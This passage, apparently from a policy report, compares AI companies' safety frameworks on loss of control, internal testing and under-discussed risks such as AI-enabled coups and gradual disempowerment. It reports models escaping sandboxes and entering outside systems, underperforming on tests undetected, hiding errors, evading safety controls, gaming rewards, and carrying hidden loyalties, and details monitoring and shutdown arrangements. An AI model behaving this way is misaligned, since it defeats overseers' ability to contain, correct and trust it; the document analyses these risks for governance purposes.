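If a model could contribute substantially to one of the scenarios, Meta may deploy it only after safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". The same condition applies to continued development if that could contribute to a scenario. This is nearly a binding rule, but the main weakness is that Meta's safeguards against loss of control are mostly plans, such as expanding its detection systems and writing safety cases before they are needed.

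Meta's framework has two more specific gaps. It lists a model's escape from the company's systems, including by copying its own weights, as an emerging risk but sets no threshold for it, even though the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were failures of containment. Meta also reserves the right to publish a model's weights, after which anyone can run the model without Meta's monitors. Publishing them would remove one of the two means of control that Meta tracks, but its loss-of-control tests include no separate rule for open releases.

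It is unclear whether Meta weakened its promise to stop development. In the earlier version, Meta wrote that if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development". The new version changes the label for that threshold from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the Future of Life Institute lists Meta among the companies that have weakened or voided their pledges to pause. But Meta still cannot continue developing such a model without adequate safeguards, so if it cannot reduce the risk, both versions require it to stop. The new version also covers more models, because in most cases a model now only has to contribute substantially to a catastrophe to cross the high or critical threshold, whereas previously it had to "uniquely enable" one.

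### xAI's threshold and what MASK measures

xAI's August 2025 framework named loss of control as one of two major risk categories, alongside malicious use (xAI, 2025). But xAI's criterion for releasing a model was "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", according to a critic's post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*.

MASK tests whether a model will say something it believes to be false. Its main merit is that it separates honesty from accuracy. Testers first ask neutral questions to find out what the model believes, then give it a reason to lie and compare the answers. Suppose a model, asked neutrally, says that a drug failed its clinical trial. The tester then tells it to act as the manufacturer's press officer and asks whether the drug works. The model has lied if it says yes, but not if it avoids the question. A model that wrongly believed all along that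 the drug worked would be mistaken but honest if it said yes.

A model's honesty matters for control, because people find it harder to oversee a system that readily tells them things it believes to be false. But MASK leaves out most of what loss of control involves:

- **Actions.** MASK scores statements. An agent could copy itself to an outside server because its task seemed to require it, then report truthfully that it had done so.
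- **The source of the pressure.** In MASK, the reason to lie comes from the instructions. A model that lies as a press officer is arguably doing as it was told, which is different from deceiving people in pursuit of its own aims.
- **Ability.** The score does not show whether a model could disable a monitor, hide a flaw in code or resist being shut down.
- **Recognising the test.** A model with hidden aims could answer honestly whenever it suspected an evaluation.

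A good score on MASK would be very weak evidence that people could control a model, though the critic's conclusion that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment" is slightly too strong.

The limit of one in two is also hard to defend, because xAI did not tie it to any level of danger. A model that lies 49% of the time under pressure would pass. If that model gave five independent reports under the same pressure, all five would be truthful only about 3% of the time (0.51⁵). Meta's example limit appears to be looser still. If its 40% is the share of honest answers, a model could fail in 60% of cases and still meet the limit. However, Meta combines the figure with tests of ability, whereas xAI uses its limit as the only criterion.

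xAI soon had a model that exceeded the limit. A week after publishing the framework, it announced the release of Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, as *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports. xAI explained that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in areas open to misuse, and that few people would use it as a general assistant, so the result did not "currently pose serious concerns".

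The first reason has some merit, since a weaker model can do less damage. The second is a reason for more concern, because a coding agent runs programs and often has access to a company's systems, which gives it more opportunity to escape control than a chatbot has. xAI may not have technically broken its framework, which described thresholds that it "may utilize". But the episode shows that the threshold did not decide whether xAI released a model. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute likewise found no procedure connecting a breach of xAI's thresholds to the company's deployment decisions.

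xAI has since replaced the framework twice. On December 31, 2025, xAI (2025) issued a version written to comply with SB 53, which kept the two categories of risk and still promised quantitative thresholds. The next version, which xAI (2026) put into effect on June 30, 2026, adopts the four risks in the EU Code of Practice and much of the Code's terminology. It contains no MASK limit and no other numerical threshold.

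xAI now promises to proceed with a model only if its risks are "acceptable", and refers to "risk tiers" without publishing them. It describes exact scenarios for loss of control as speculative. It still tests for some of the relevant behaviour, and its April *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) treats loss of control as one of two main areas of assessment. Even so, loss of control went from "given a threshold" to "named" in xAI's framework, while the framework's list of risks grew.

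Dropping a poor threshold is not much of a loss in itself. But a numerical limit would make a release like that of Grok Code Fast 1 much easier to challenge under SB 53 than a promise of only acceptable risk would, which gave xAI a reason to remove the number. The company may also have concluded that MASK was a bad measure, or moved its thresholds into documents for the EU's AI Office, which outsiders cannot read.

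### Cohere's exclusion and the evidence since

By contrast, Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, explained why it would not manage loss of control at all. Cohere (2025) notes that other companies set thresholds for catastrophic risks such as nuclear weapons, autonomy and self-replication, but argues that studies of whether these abilities will arise and cause harm are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". It restricts its own assurance work to risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". When it announced the framework, Cohere said more bluntly that it was "not focused on speculative risks".

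This position was defensible in February 2025, but Cohere gave little support for it. Its only detailed example was biology. Cohere objected that studies examined access to information but not the other steps in building a weapon, and that they did not systematically compare AI models with the internet. It made no comparable criticism of research on autonomy or self-replication.

By Cohere's own standard, the exclusion is no longer justified. Models have since broken into outside systems, and OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on tests without being detected. The Future of Life Institute describes how Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run. People have now observed, and partly measured, autonomous behaviour that gets past a developer's controls. These events don't show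 that catastrophe is likely, and researchers still disagree about how to measure that likelihood.

A better argument for Cohere would be that these results come from the most capable models, which do not include its own. That might well justify doing less, but Cohere would also have to state how capable a model must be before the exclusion ends, which its framework does not do.

Cohere also assesses risks in the setting where businesses use its models, and rates some kinds of misuse as unlikely because employers control what their staff do with company systems. This reasoning works for a model running inside a bank, but less well for Cohere's *Command A+*, a May 2026 model whose Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use and modify it, including people with no employer watching them.

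Cohere's rule for launching a model leaves a further gap. Cohere considers a model acceptable if tests show "no significant regressions" from earlier versions, and calls this its "bright line". If a safety score fell by one point with each release, too little to count as significant, every launch would pass even though the score would be ten points lower after ten releases. The rule also misses new dangers, such as a model becoming able to evade a monitor for the first time, because there is no earlier score to compare with.

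Cohere does deal with one small part of the problem. Its list of deployment risks includes "excessive agency", a term from software security for giving a model more freedom to act than it needs. Limiting a model's permissions protects against loss of control, and Cohere could extend those limits without settling how likely catastrophe is or accepting any of the research it distrusts.

Of the companies in the table that lack a threshold, only Cohere has published a reason that anybody can check against later events. NVIDIA may have a reason for not listing loss of control, but the *International AI Safety Report*'s list does not include one.

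### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) now includes loss of control among its "tracked high-risk capabilities". Microsoft defines it as a model's ability to undermine human control through "adaptive, deceptive, or self-reinforcing mechanisms". The framework describes four levels of risk for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, but none for loss of control or harmful manipulation. Microsoft says it is still researching how to evaluate models and set acceptance criteria for those two. "Tracked" therefore means much less here than in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, where a tracked risk has thresholds.

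Microsoft's levels for autonomy are more concrete. Microsoft rates a model low if the model can do software tasks that take a person less than an hour, and medium if it can manage a few hours' work but needs help with complicated errors. It rates a model high if the model can do several days' work alone or "the vast majority of coding tasks" as well as human experts, and critical if it can fully automate AI research at a fraction of the cost.

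Models rated high or critical need safeguards that bring them back to medium or low before release. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. For biological weapons, a company can lower the rating by training a model to refuse dangerous requests. It is hard to see what would lower the rating of a model that is simply very good at programming, other than making it worse at the work customers want it for. Microsoft will probably have to rewrite the definition of that level or interpret it loosely, and either would weaken its firmest rule on autonomy.

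Amazon's framework lists neither loss of control nor autonomy. Its three thresholds cover weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and all concern abilities that could cause harm "if misused". A model reaches the research threshold if it can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous models. Amazon describes the danger mainly as faster progress towards better weapons and hacking tools.

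Amazon's safeguards are therefore meant to stop people from drawing out the dangerous ability or stealing the model, and Amazon promises not to deploy a model publicly without them. But if a model reached the research threshold and Amazon used it only to design its next model, no outsider could misuse it. Amazon could then satisfy the framework without checking whether the model was tampering with its successor, even though misalignment might matter most at this threshold.

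### Companies with no framework

According to METR, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI, 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute signed the Seoul commitments but published no framework. IBM has only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud still had no published frameworks when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence on June 3, 2026. Of the three, only Z.ai had broken a promise, because the other two had never signed the Seoul commitments. The institute also urged the French company Mistral to publish a framework and criticised its leaders for consistently playing down the risks of advanced AI.

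Chinese companies without a framework may still work on safety. The institute credits Z.ai with some protections against threats from internal deployment, and found that Alibaba Cloud disclosed more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency towards misalignment. But its reviewers thought that the companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiative. They described leaving the most serious risks entirely to the government as "complete passivity". The reviewers were judging from outside, and only Z.ai among the three companies answered the institute's survey. A company that expects its government to set the rules may see less point in writing its own, especially if the laws that require frameworks are European and American.

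### What the omissions have in common

Differences in model capability only partly explain why some companies leave out loss of control. A company with less capable models has less reason to plan for losing control of them, and the three companies with the most detailed coverage also lead the field. But in 2025, Naver listed loss of control and Meta did not, although Meta was training much larger models. Capability also cannot explain why Cohere and Amazon wrote frameworks for future risks but left out loss of control, because a threshold is meant to be in place before any model reaches it.

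Lack of expertise explains how well companies cover loss of control better than it explains whether they cover it at all. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, yet xAI named loss of control before Meta or Microsoft did. It relies on a single public benchmark, as one would expect of a company without people to design its own tests. Amazon left out loss of control, but it thanks METR, which specialises in testing what models can do autonomously, for feedback on its framework. Amazon is therefore unlikely to have been unaware of the risk. Cohere took advice from the Centre for Democracy and Technology and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which work mostly on the effects of technology on rights and society. Companies choose their advisers, though, so the choice may reflect a company's priorities as much as it shapes them.

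Business models matter at least for Cohere, which cites its customers' needs as a reason for its priorities. But Microsoft and Amazon both sell AI to businesses through large cloud services, and only Microsoft names loss of control. NVIDIA makes most of its money from chips, which might leave it less interested in the risks of its own models, but one company is not much evidence. Publishing weights is a more promising explanation. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai all release models that people can download, and none has published a framework. A developer that cannot monitor or withdraw a model after release could not keep many of the usual promises. However, Meta allows for open releases, and its loss-of-control section is the most detailed of the nine.

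The hardest explanation to test is that companies leave out a risk because admitting it would hurt them, since no company publishes an estimate of that harm. The closest thing to direct evidence is xAI's decision to release a coding model that had failed the company's only test for loss of control. That decision shows how xAI treated a threshold when it affected a product, but xAI had still included the risk in its framework.

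Legal duties match the 2026 changes more closely than any of these. Microsoft says in its change log that its update followed the EU Code and the laws of California and New York, and the first change it lists is the addition of loss of control and manipulation. xAI cites the Code as the source of its four risks. Meta gives no legal reason and has not signed the Code, but its framework matches SB 53 in covering loss of control and omitting manipulation. Meta also now promises to give the authorities summaries of the risks of internal use, as SB 53 requires.

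The law explains which risks these companies name, but not how thoroughly they address them. Under similar pressure, Meta wrote two stages of tests, Microsoft promised research and xAI removed its only number. Amazon fits the pattern least well because, although it signed the Code, its public framework of February 2025 lists neither loss of control nor manipulation. The company may have given the AI Office a fuller version.

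## Harm during training, testing and internal use

In a framework built around release, the company chooses safeguards after testing a model and before customers use it. This order works better for a chatbot, which can do little harm until somebody asks it a question, than for an agent, which can run programs and reach networks during training and testing.

Capability tests are a weak point. To find out the most a model can do, testers remove its safeguards, give it tools and set it hard tasks. Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that hacking tests reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving its test environment on each run, the chance that it gets out at least once in 10,000 runs is about 63%. Safeguards that depend on the test result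 cannot prevent an escape during the test, because the company doesn't have the result yet.

According to METR's comparison of safety frameworks, companies typically test models during training as well as before and after deployment. These tests measure what a model can do, but separate controls are needed to limit what it can access before release.

### What each company promises before release

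OpenAI has the strictest rule, but it takes effect late. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework requires only security controls during development until a model reaches Critical. Its rule on misalignment safeguards for a model rated High in cybersecurity applies only to "large-scale internal deployment". A test of such a model, or a trial by ten engineers, would probably not count as large-scale.

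OpenAI's other document, the Frontier Governance Framework, is narrower. It defines systemic risk to include harm from developing a model, but its assessment process covers released models and only "in some cases" internal ones. OpenAI doesn't specify which cases.

Google DeepMind's rule depends on how a model will be used. A model that reaches the stealth threshold needs approval before it helps build security systems, but it could draft staff newsletters without approval.

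Anthropic reports on internal use of its models more fully than the other companies do. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* includes preventing dangerous use "within Anthropic itself", but as a public goal, not a promise.

| Stage | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Security controls at High; a halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Security the company considers adequate | Reporting, with no duty to stop |
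| Capability tests | No rule beyond those for training | No rule beyond those for training | No rule beyond those for training |
| Limited internal use | No rule beyond those for training | Approval if the use is high-risk | Reporting, if the model has enough access and people rely on it |
| Large-scale internal use | Misalignment safeguards if the model is High in cybersecurity | Approval if the use is high-risk, with a safety case at critical levels | Reporting, with no duty to stop |

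Meta and Microsoft promise to stop developing a model if they cannot reduce its risk enough. Amazon promises only that it will not deploy such a model publicly.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

By July 2026, OpenAI had disclosed that models had escaped from a sealed test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. The disclosure led Anthropic to investigate its own tests, and on July 30 it reported three cases in which Claude models had entered real computer systems without permission. The models had been told they had no internet connection, but an outside organisation's test environment was connected by mistake.

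On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. In this case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

Anthropic's models were running without their usual protections against hacking, which testers have to remove to measure the models' full ability. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about the models customers use, which have those protections, but much better evidence about testing, where removing them is routine.

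OpenAI partly foresaw the danger in its framework, writing in April 2025 that a model with Critical cyber ability might hack "OpenAI infrastructure". But its rule for developing Critical models did not apply to the model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not rated that model Critical. The first model it placed at that level was Astra, which OpenAI said was not involved in the break-in.

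In practice, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its leading training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every test or training run in which a model used tools. So the company already monitored activity that customers never see, but misjudged which parts of it were most dangerous.

Anthropic's framework covers these incidents less well. Its August risk report counts only sabotage that makes a global catastrophe substantially more likely, so all of these incidents could fall outside the framework's main concern.

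Anthropic attributed the July incidents partly to recklessness and partly to motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence so that it can keep believing what suits its task. It had described both tendencies in earlier reports on its models, but conceded in its later assessment that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests aimed at such behaviour, including a deliberately faulty hacking exercise that a model cannot solve within the rules.

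By early September, METR had published an independent review of OpenAI's incident, while Anthropic was still planning an outside review, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

In September, OpenAI described six more incidents under a new system for reporting misalignment, including cases in which models hid errors, according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026). Separately, OpenAI reported that it had paused the internal deployment of a new long-running model after the model worked around safety controls. That case is direct evidence that a problem can arise in internal use, without a release or a capability test.

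### Faults that begin in training

Containing a model limits the damage it can do but doesn't explain why it tried to cause harm. Anthropic traces much misaligned behaviour to flawed reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. If a task rewards cheating, or is impossible without it, the model may learn to cheat elsewhere.

In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and gaming a reward for honesty. By spring, staff were producing training tasks faster than the company could check them. Anthropic froze changes to its production tasks for about a month from April and flagged more than 10% of them for problems during that time. Even then, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

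To see what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real tasks that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

The comparison is good evidence that faulty tasks can cause dangerous behaviour, because the model was the same apart from the added training. It is weaker evidence about the July incidents, because Anthropic made faulty tasks far more common than usual. Anthropic offers the link to July only as a hypothesis.

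The finding matters for a framework because a capability threshold does not measure the quality of training. Two models could score the same on a hacking test even if only one had learned that breaking the rules earns reward. A company can inspect its training tasks directly, so it could promise to check them without first solving the harder problem of detecting a model's hidden aims.

### What the companies changed

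OpenAI applied one binding rule before release. On August 7 it said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level of cyber capability, and that it would slow development until it had the right safeguards. Its framework required this, according to Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the slowdown possibly the first public case of a leading company slowing a model because of cyber concerns.

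The framework uses the word "halt", which is stronger than "slow". OpenAI continued some training and testing of Astra under stricter controls and paused the rest. This complies with the framework if those controls were the safeguards OpenAI had to specify, but OpenAI decided whether they were.

Most of the other changes are statements of practice, which the company can alter without amending its framework.

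| Date in 2026 | Document | Main change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | OpenAI's notice on Astra | Slower development under stricter controls | Applies a binding framework rule |
| August 18 | OpenAI's post on pacing | Paused training, wider monitoring, stronger isolation | Practice, with a promise to revise the framework |
| August 31 | Anthropic's post on security and alignment | Real-time blocking in tests, conditions for outside testers | Practice |
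| September 28 | OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases | A written safety argument before training continues | Guidelines that OpenAI had begun to adopt |
| November 18 | OpenAI's account of risk management | Separate safeguards for research, internal use and release | Description of practice |

In the August post, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI now monitors all such training, and all tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert is among the most serious, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of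 running the monitored models.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) took the post as an admission that OpenAI's rulebook was outdated. OpenAI's own wording was milder, promising to extend the framework across training.

Anthropic briefly stopped its internal hacking tests and paused those run by outside organisations. It then built a system that blocks a suspicious action before the model can carry it out, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices. Under these practices, tests must run without internet access by default, and testers should verify this before they begin.

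Testers should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling a model that it has no access. If somebody misconfigures the environment and the model does have access, the instruction still applies, but a false claim may lead the model to doubt that anything it sees is real.

Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. That spring, its security programme had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work but missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company had mostly reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards.

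### Safety cases before training continues

Engineers in other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases to justify deploying a system, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In its September guidelines, OpenAI wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation earlier, before continuing any leading reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

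卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the process would work. The training team writes an argument covering the model's alignment, containment and monitoring. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the documents. Any one of them can veto the run.

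OpenAI wants training to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. It also wants staff to trace where a misaligned model's output has gone, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). Tracing matters because a company may have used the model to write or grade training data for another model, so a flaw could outlast the model that introduced it.

The individual vetoes help because research leaders cannot outvote the head of safety. Still, everyone with a veto works for the company and has reason to want the training to succeed. OpenAI would hold the leaders of a training run accountable for its safety in their performance reviews, which might offset some of that incentive.

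OpenAI seems to have been acting on similar concerns while it wrote the guidelines. On September 29, 凤凰网 reported that the company had paused training of its latest model because of a growing number of reports that agents were gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the arrangements as of November. OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitors find that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The 35 seconds do not include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do.

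Outsiders can now check some of this from inside an AI company. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest and on when the assessors may publish.

### What governments ask for

SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also describe how it reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company. The law gives evading oversight as only one example of internal risk, but it is the only one that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers, and only in some cases.

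The law probably would not have required developers to report the summer's break-ins. A developer must report a loss of control to the state if it causes death or injury. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to defeat its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model that breaks into another company's network without injuring anyone may meet neither condition.

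European law is harder to interpret. The EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market, so a company could argue that the exclusion covers tests of an unreleased model. But the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and these models did reach real systems.

That reply has a weakness. The Act defines real-world testing as a trial outside a laboratory or simulation, and an accidental escape from a simulation does not obviously fit that definition. The British test comes closer, because the testers meant the model to have internet access.

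Another part of the Act offers a stronger argument for coverage. It requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from development as well as from sale and use. That duty would mean little if a company could disregard everything that happened before release. The most natural reading is that a company may run the test without permission under the Act, but once it sells such a model in Europe, it must account for the risks of how it develops models. The hardest case would still be a model that a company uses for years and never sells.

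In the summer's incidents, the testing itself caused the harm, but even supporters of closer oversight often focus on a model's release. Singer, Bateman and colleagues, for example, write that many governments will want confidence in a model's safety testing before they allow its deployment.

### Cost, habit or failure to foresee

The general danger was foreseeable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* records that OpenAI had limited development by risk level since 2023. The companies failed to foresee more specific problems. OpenAI underestimated a particular model, and Anthropic overlooked tests that other organisations ran.

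The habit of regulating products at release better explains why the written rules are weakest before then. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to others, the EU excludes testing before sale, and most company thresholds control customer access. This habit can form without anyone trying to avoid costs. But regulation can start before release. Aircraft makers, for example, need permission to fly a prototype because a crash could hurt people on the ground.

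Avoiding delay is a poor explanation for the whole gap. OpenAI promised to halt development if a model reached Critical before any law required it to, and Anthropic froze its training tasks for a month before the July incidents. A company concerned only with speed would have done neither. But avoiding delay may explain why OpenAI set its strict rule at Critical, since no model reached that level for more than a year and the promise delayed nothing in that time.

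The companies also have a practical reason to describe their new safeguards in posts before writing them into frameworks. Monitoring takes computing power that could train or run models, and OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research from the new security work. A promise in a framework would make the expense and delays harder to avoid, and in California a company could be fined for breaking it. The wait to add the safeguards to frameworks is not yet strong evidence of reluctance, because the safeguards were still changing and OpenAI had said it was writing a framework for them. Anthropic has less of an excuse for a long wait, because it had already revised its policy several times in 2026.

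## Risks that neither companies nor governments say much about

Four large risks are missing from most company frameworks and barely appear in government documents: a seizure of power by the people who control advanced AI, a gradual loss of human influence, failures among many interacting agents, and dangers that nobody has identified yet. Companies have an obvious reason to keep quiet about what their own leaders might do with AI. But the way they design frameworks would tend to leave out all four risks even without that motive.

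### Assumptions built into frameworks

Companies set thresholds for individual models. Under its current framework, Google DeepMind compares each new model with a set of capability levels, and if the model reaches none of them, the company treats it as posing "an acceptable level of risk". Checking models one at a time works for a model that might help somebody build a weapon, but not for a danger that comes from many models together.

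Companies also look for harm that is sudden and easy to count. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI follows SB 53 in giving the example of large-scale deaths or damage "arising from a single incident". Other harms can qualify only if they are "foreseeable and material".

Finally, companies assume that they will guard against threats from the model or from other people, and that the company itself is not a threat. Google DeepMind defines misuse as harm by "threat actors" using deployed or stolen models, and it must judge its safeguards against misuse acceptable only before external deployment. OpenAI likewise requires safeguards against biological misuse at its High threshold only before external release. Neither rule would stop an executive from using an unrestricted internal model to plan an attack.

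### Seizures of power by AI developers

Taking over a country by force has always required the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson et al., 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check by doing those people's work. The plotter might be a head of state, a general, or someone who runs an AI company. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that openly obey only that leader, or a small group could keep the strongest models to itself and use them for hacking and planning.

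Somebody could also train a model with a hidden loyalty, so that it serves its users normally but advances one person's interests when it can. Suppose a chief executive has a small team build such a model, and the company then uses it to help train its successor. The model could pass on the loyalty. Two generations later, the armed forces might buy a model whose loyalty is unknown to them and to nearly everyone who built it.

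A model that openly helps its developer's chief executive take power is doing what its developer wants, so this is misuse and not an alignment risk. Hidden loyalties are harder to classify because the model carries out the intentions of the person who trained it but goes against those of the company as a whole. Whether the model is misaligned depends on who counts as the developer. Testers face nearly the same problem as with deceptive alignment, because a well-behaved model may be concealing an aim. Anthropic's August risk report covers deliberately engineered misalignment as part of its argument about misalignment.

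The two risks may also occur together. A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that people who use AI to seize power have to trust the AI with that power and cannot easily have other people control it at the same time. Their attempt would therefore make it very easy for a misaligned model to seize power for itself.

Among the three leading companies, Anthropic comes closest to naming this risk. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that once models can automate top-level research, developers show that the models would not make it much easier for even the insiders with the most access to cause a catastrophe. The controls should apply to everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". But this is one of the industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

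Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by employees or models, and for training that departs from the public document describing how its models should behave. The plan applies once Anthropic meets its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic said in its amended share-sale filing of November 10, 2026 that it had met this threshold. The logs could expose a hidden loyalty, as long as the people who might plant one do not control who reads the logs. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has also had the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers, which gives it a partial check on executives.

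Google DeepMind's security controls cover "unauthorized modification" of a model, so they might catch a rogue engineer but not a leader with the authority to approve the change.

Governments say little more than companies about the concentration of power, and few of the US federal documents in Hung and colleagues' count mention it. SB 53 might cover a secretly loyal model that turned against a government department, because the law includes models that evade their user's control. It would not cover a model that openly obeyed someone plotting to seize power, unless the model helped with a weapon or acted without meaningful human oversight. Officials may see no need for a special rule because overthrowing a government is already a crime. But criminal law is a weak deterrent to plotters, because they expect to control the courts if they succeed.

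### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose control of society without any plot or rebellious model. Economies and governments serve human interests partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly, though less visibly, because these systems cannot run without people. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of US GDP for more than a century, so workers have money to spend and companies compete for it. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does all this work better and more cheaply, institutions lose much of their reason to look after people. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and so have less need to listen to them.

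Each step could look sensible to whoever takes it. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose customers to a faster competitor that does not. Some remedies could also backfire. If a government taxes AI profits and supports people who have lost their jobs, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

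Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse, and that it describes a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People interpret new technology, organise against it and sometimes change its course. They can react before it arrives, much as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank.

The objection is partly right. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, and that states with advanced AI could stop unrest before it spread. But they do not show that these effects would outweigh resistance. Jedlička does not show that resistance would be stronger either, and the alternative is hardly reassuring, because it includes major social conflict over AI.

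Whether this is an alignment risk depends on what has to be aligned. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to institutions as well as AI systems, so they would call an economy that stops serving people misaligned. It mostly does not count under the narrower definition, which concerns models acting against their developers' intent, because the drift can occur while every AI system does what it was told. A company could therefore eliminate deceptive alignment without reducing this risk.

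*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk with no single responsible agent and no single defining event. It concludes that much of this risk has to be managed downstream, in how society integrates AI and meets people's needs. That conclusion is the best argument for leaving the risk out of a company's framework. Google DeepMind mentions "structural risks" but sets no threshold for them. Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk includes "fundamental destabilization of global systems", but none of its thresholds concerns a gradual loss of influence.

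Official documents address these risks slightly better than company frameworks do. The *International AI Safety Report* covers jobs and people's ability to make their own choices, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that few government documents mention the devaluation of human work.

### A worked example

Suppose labour's share of a country's GDP falls from 60% to 20% over 20 years, while ten companies each release two models a year. If all 400 releases contribute equally, each lowers the share by a tenth of a percentage point. A company that asks whether its new model makes a catastrophe substantially more likely would correctly conclude, for every release, that it does not.

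The table applies the five tests that OpenAI uses to decide whether to track a risk.

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Passes, though Jedlička would dispute it | There is a causal path from cheap AI labour to people losing influence |
| Measurable | Fails | Testers can measure how well a model does a job, but the harm depends on who adopts it and how governments respond |
| Severe | Fails at first | OpenAI counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, and the economy may be growing |
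| Net new | Passes | The tools of 2021 could not replace most human work |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Passes only late | The harm is slow, and people can still reverse it in the early years |

OpenAI tracks only risks that pass all five tests, so it would not track gradual disempowerment. A slow risk can still pass the last test if nobody can remedy the harm, but gradual disempowerment passes it only once it is too late for safeguards to help. OpenAI also keeps a research list for risks that do not yet qualify for tracking, so failing the tests does not explain why gradual disempowerment is missing from that list.

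Even if OpenAI tracked the risk, setting a threshold for it might achieve little. A company can train a model to refuse to help build a bioweapon, but here the dangerous ability is doing ordinary work well, which is what customers pay for. If one company withheld its model, the other nine could supply its customers.

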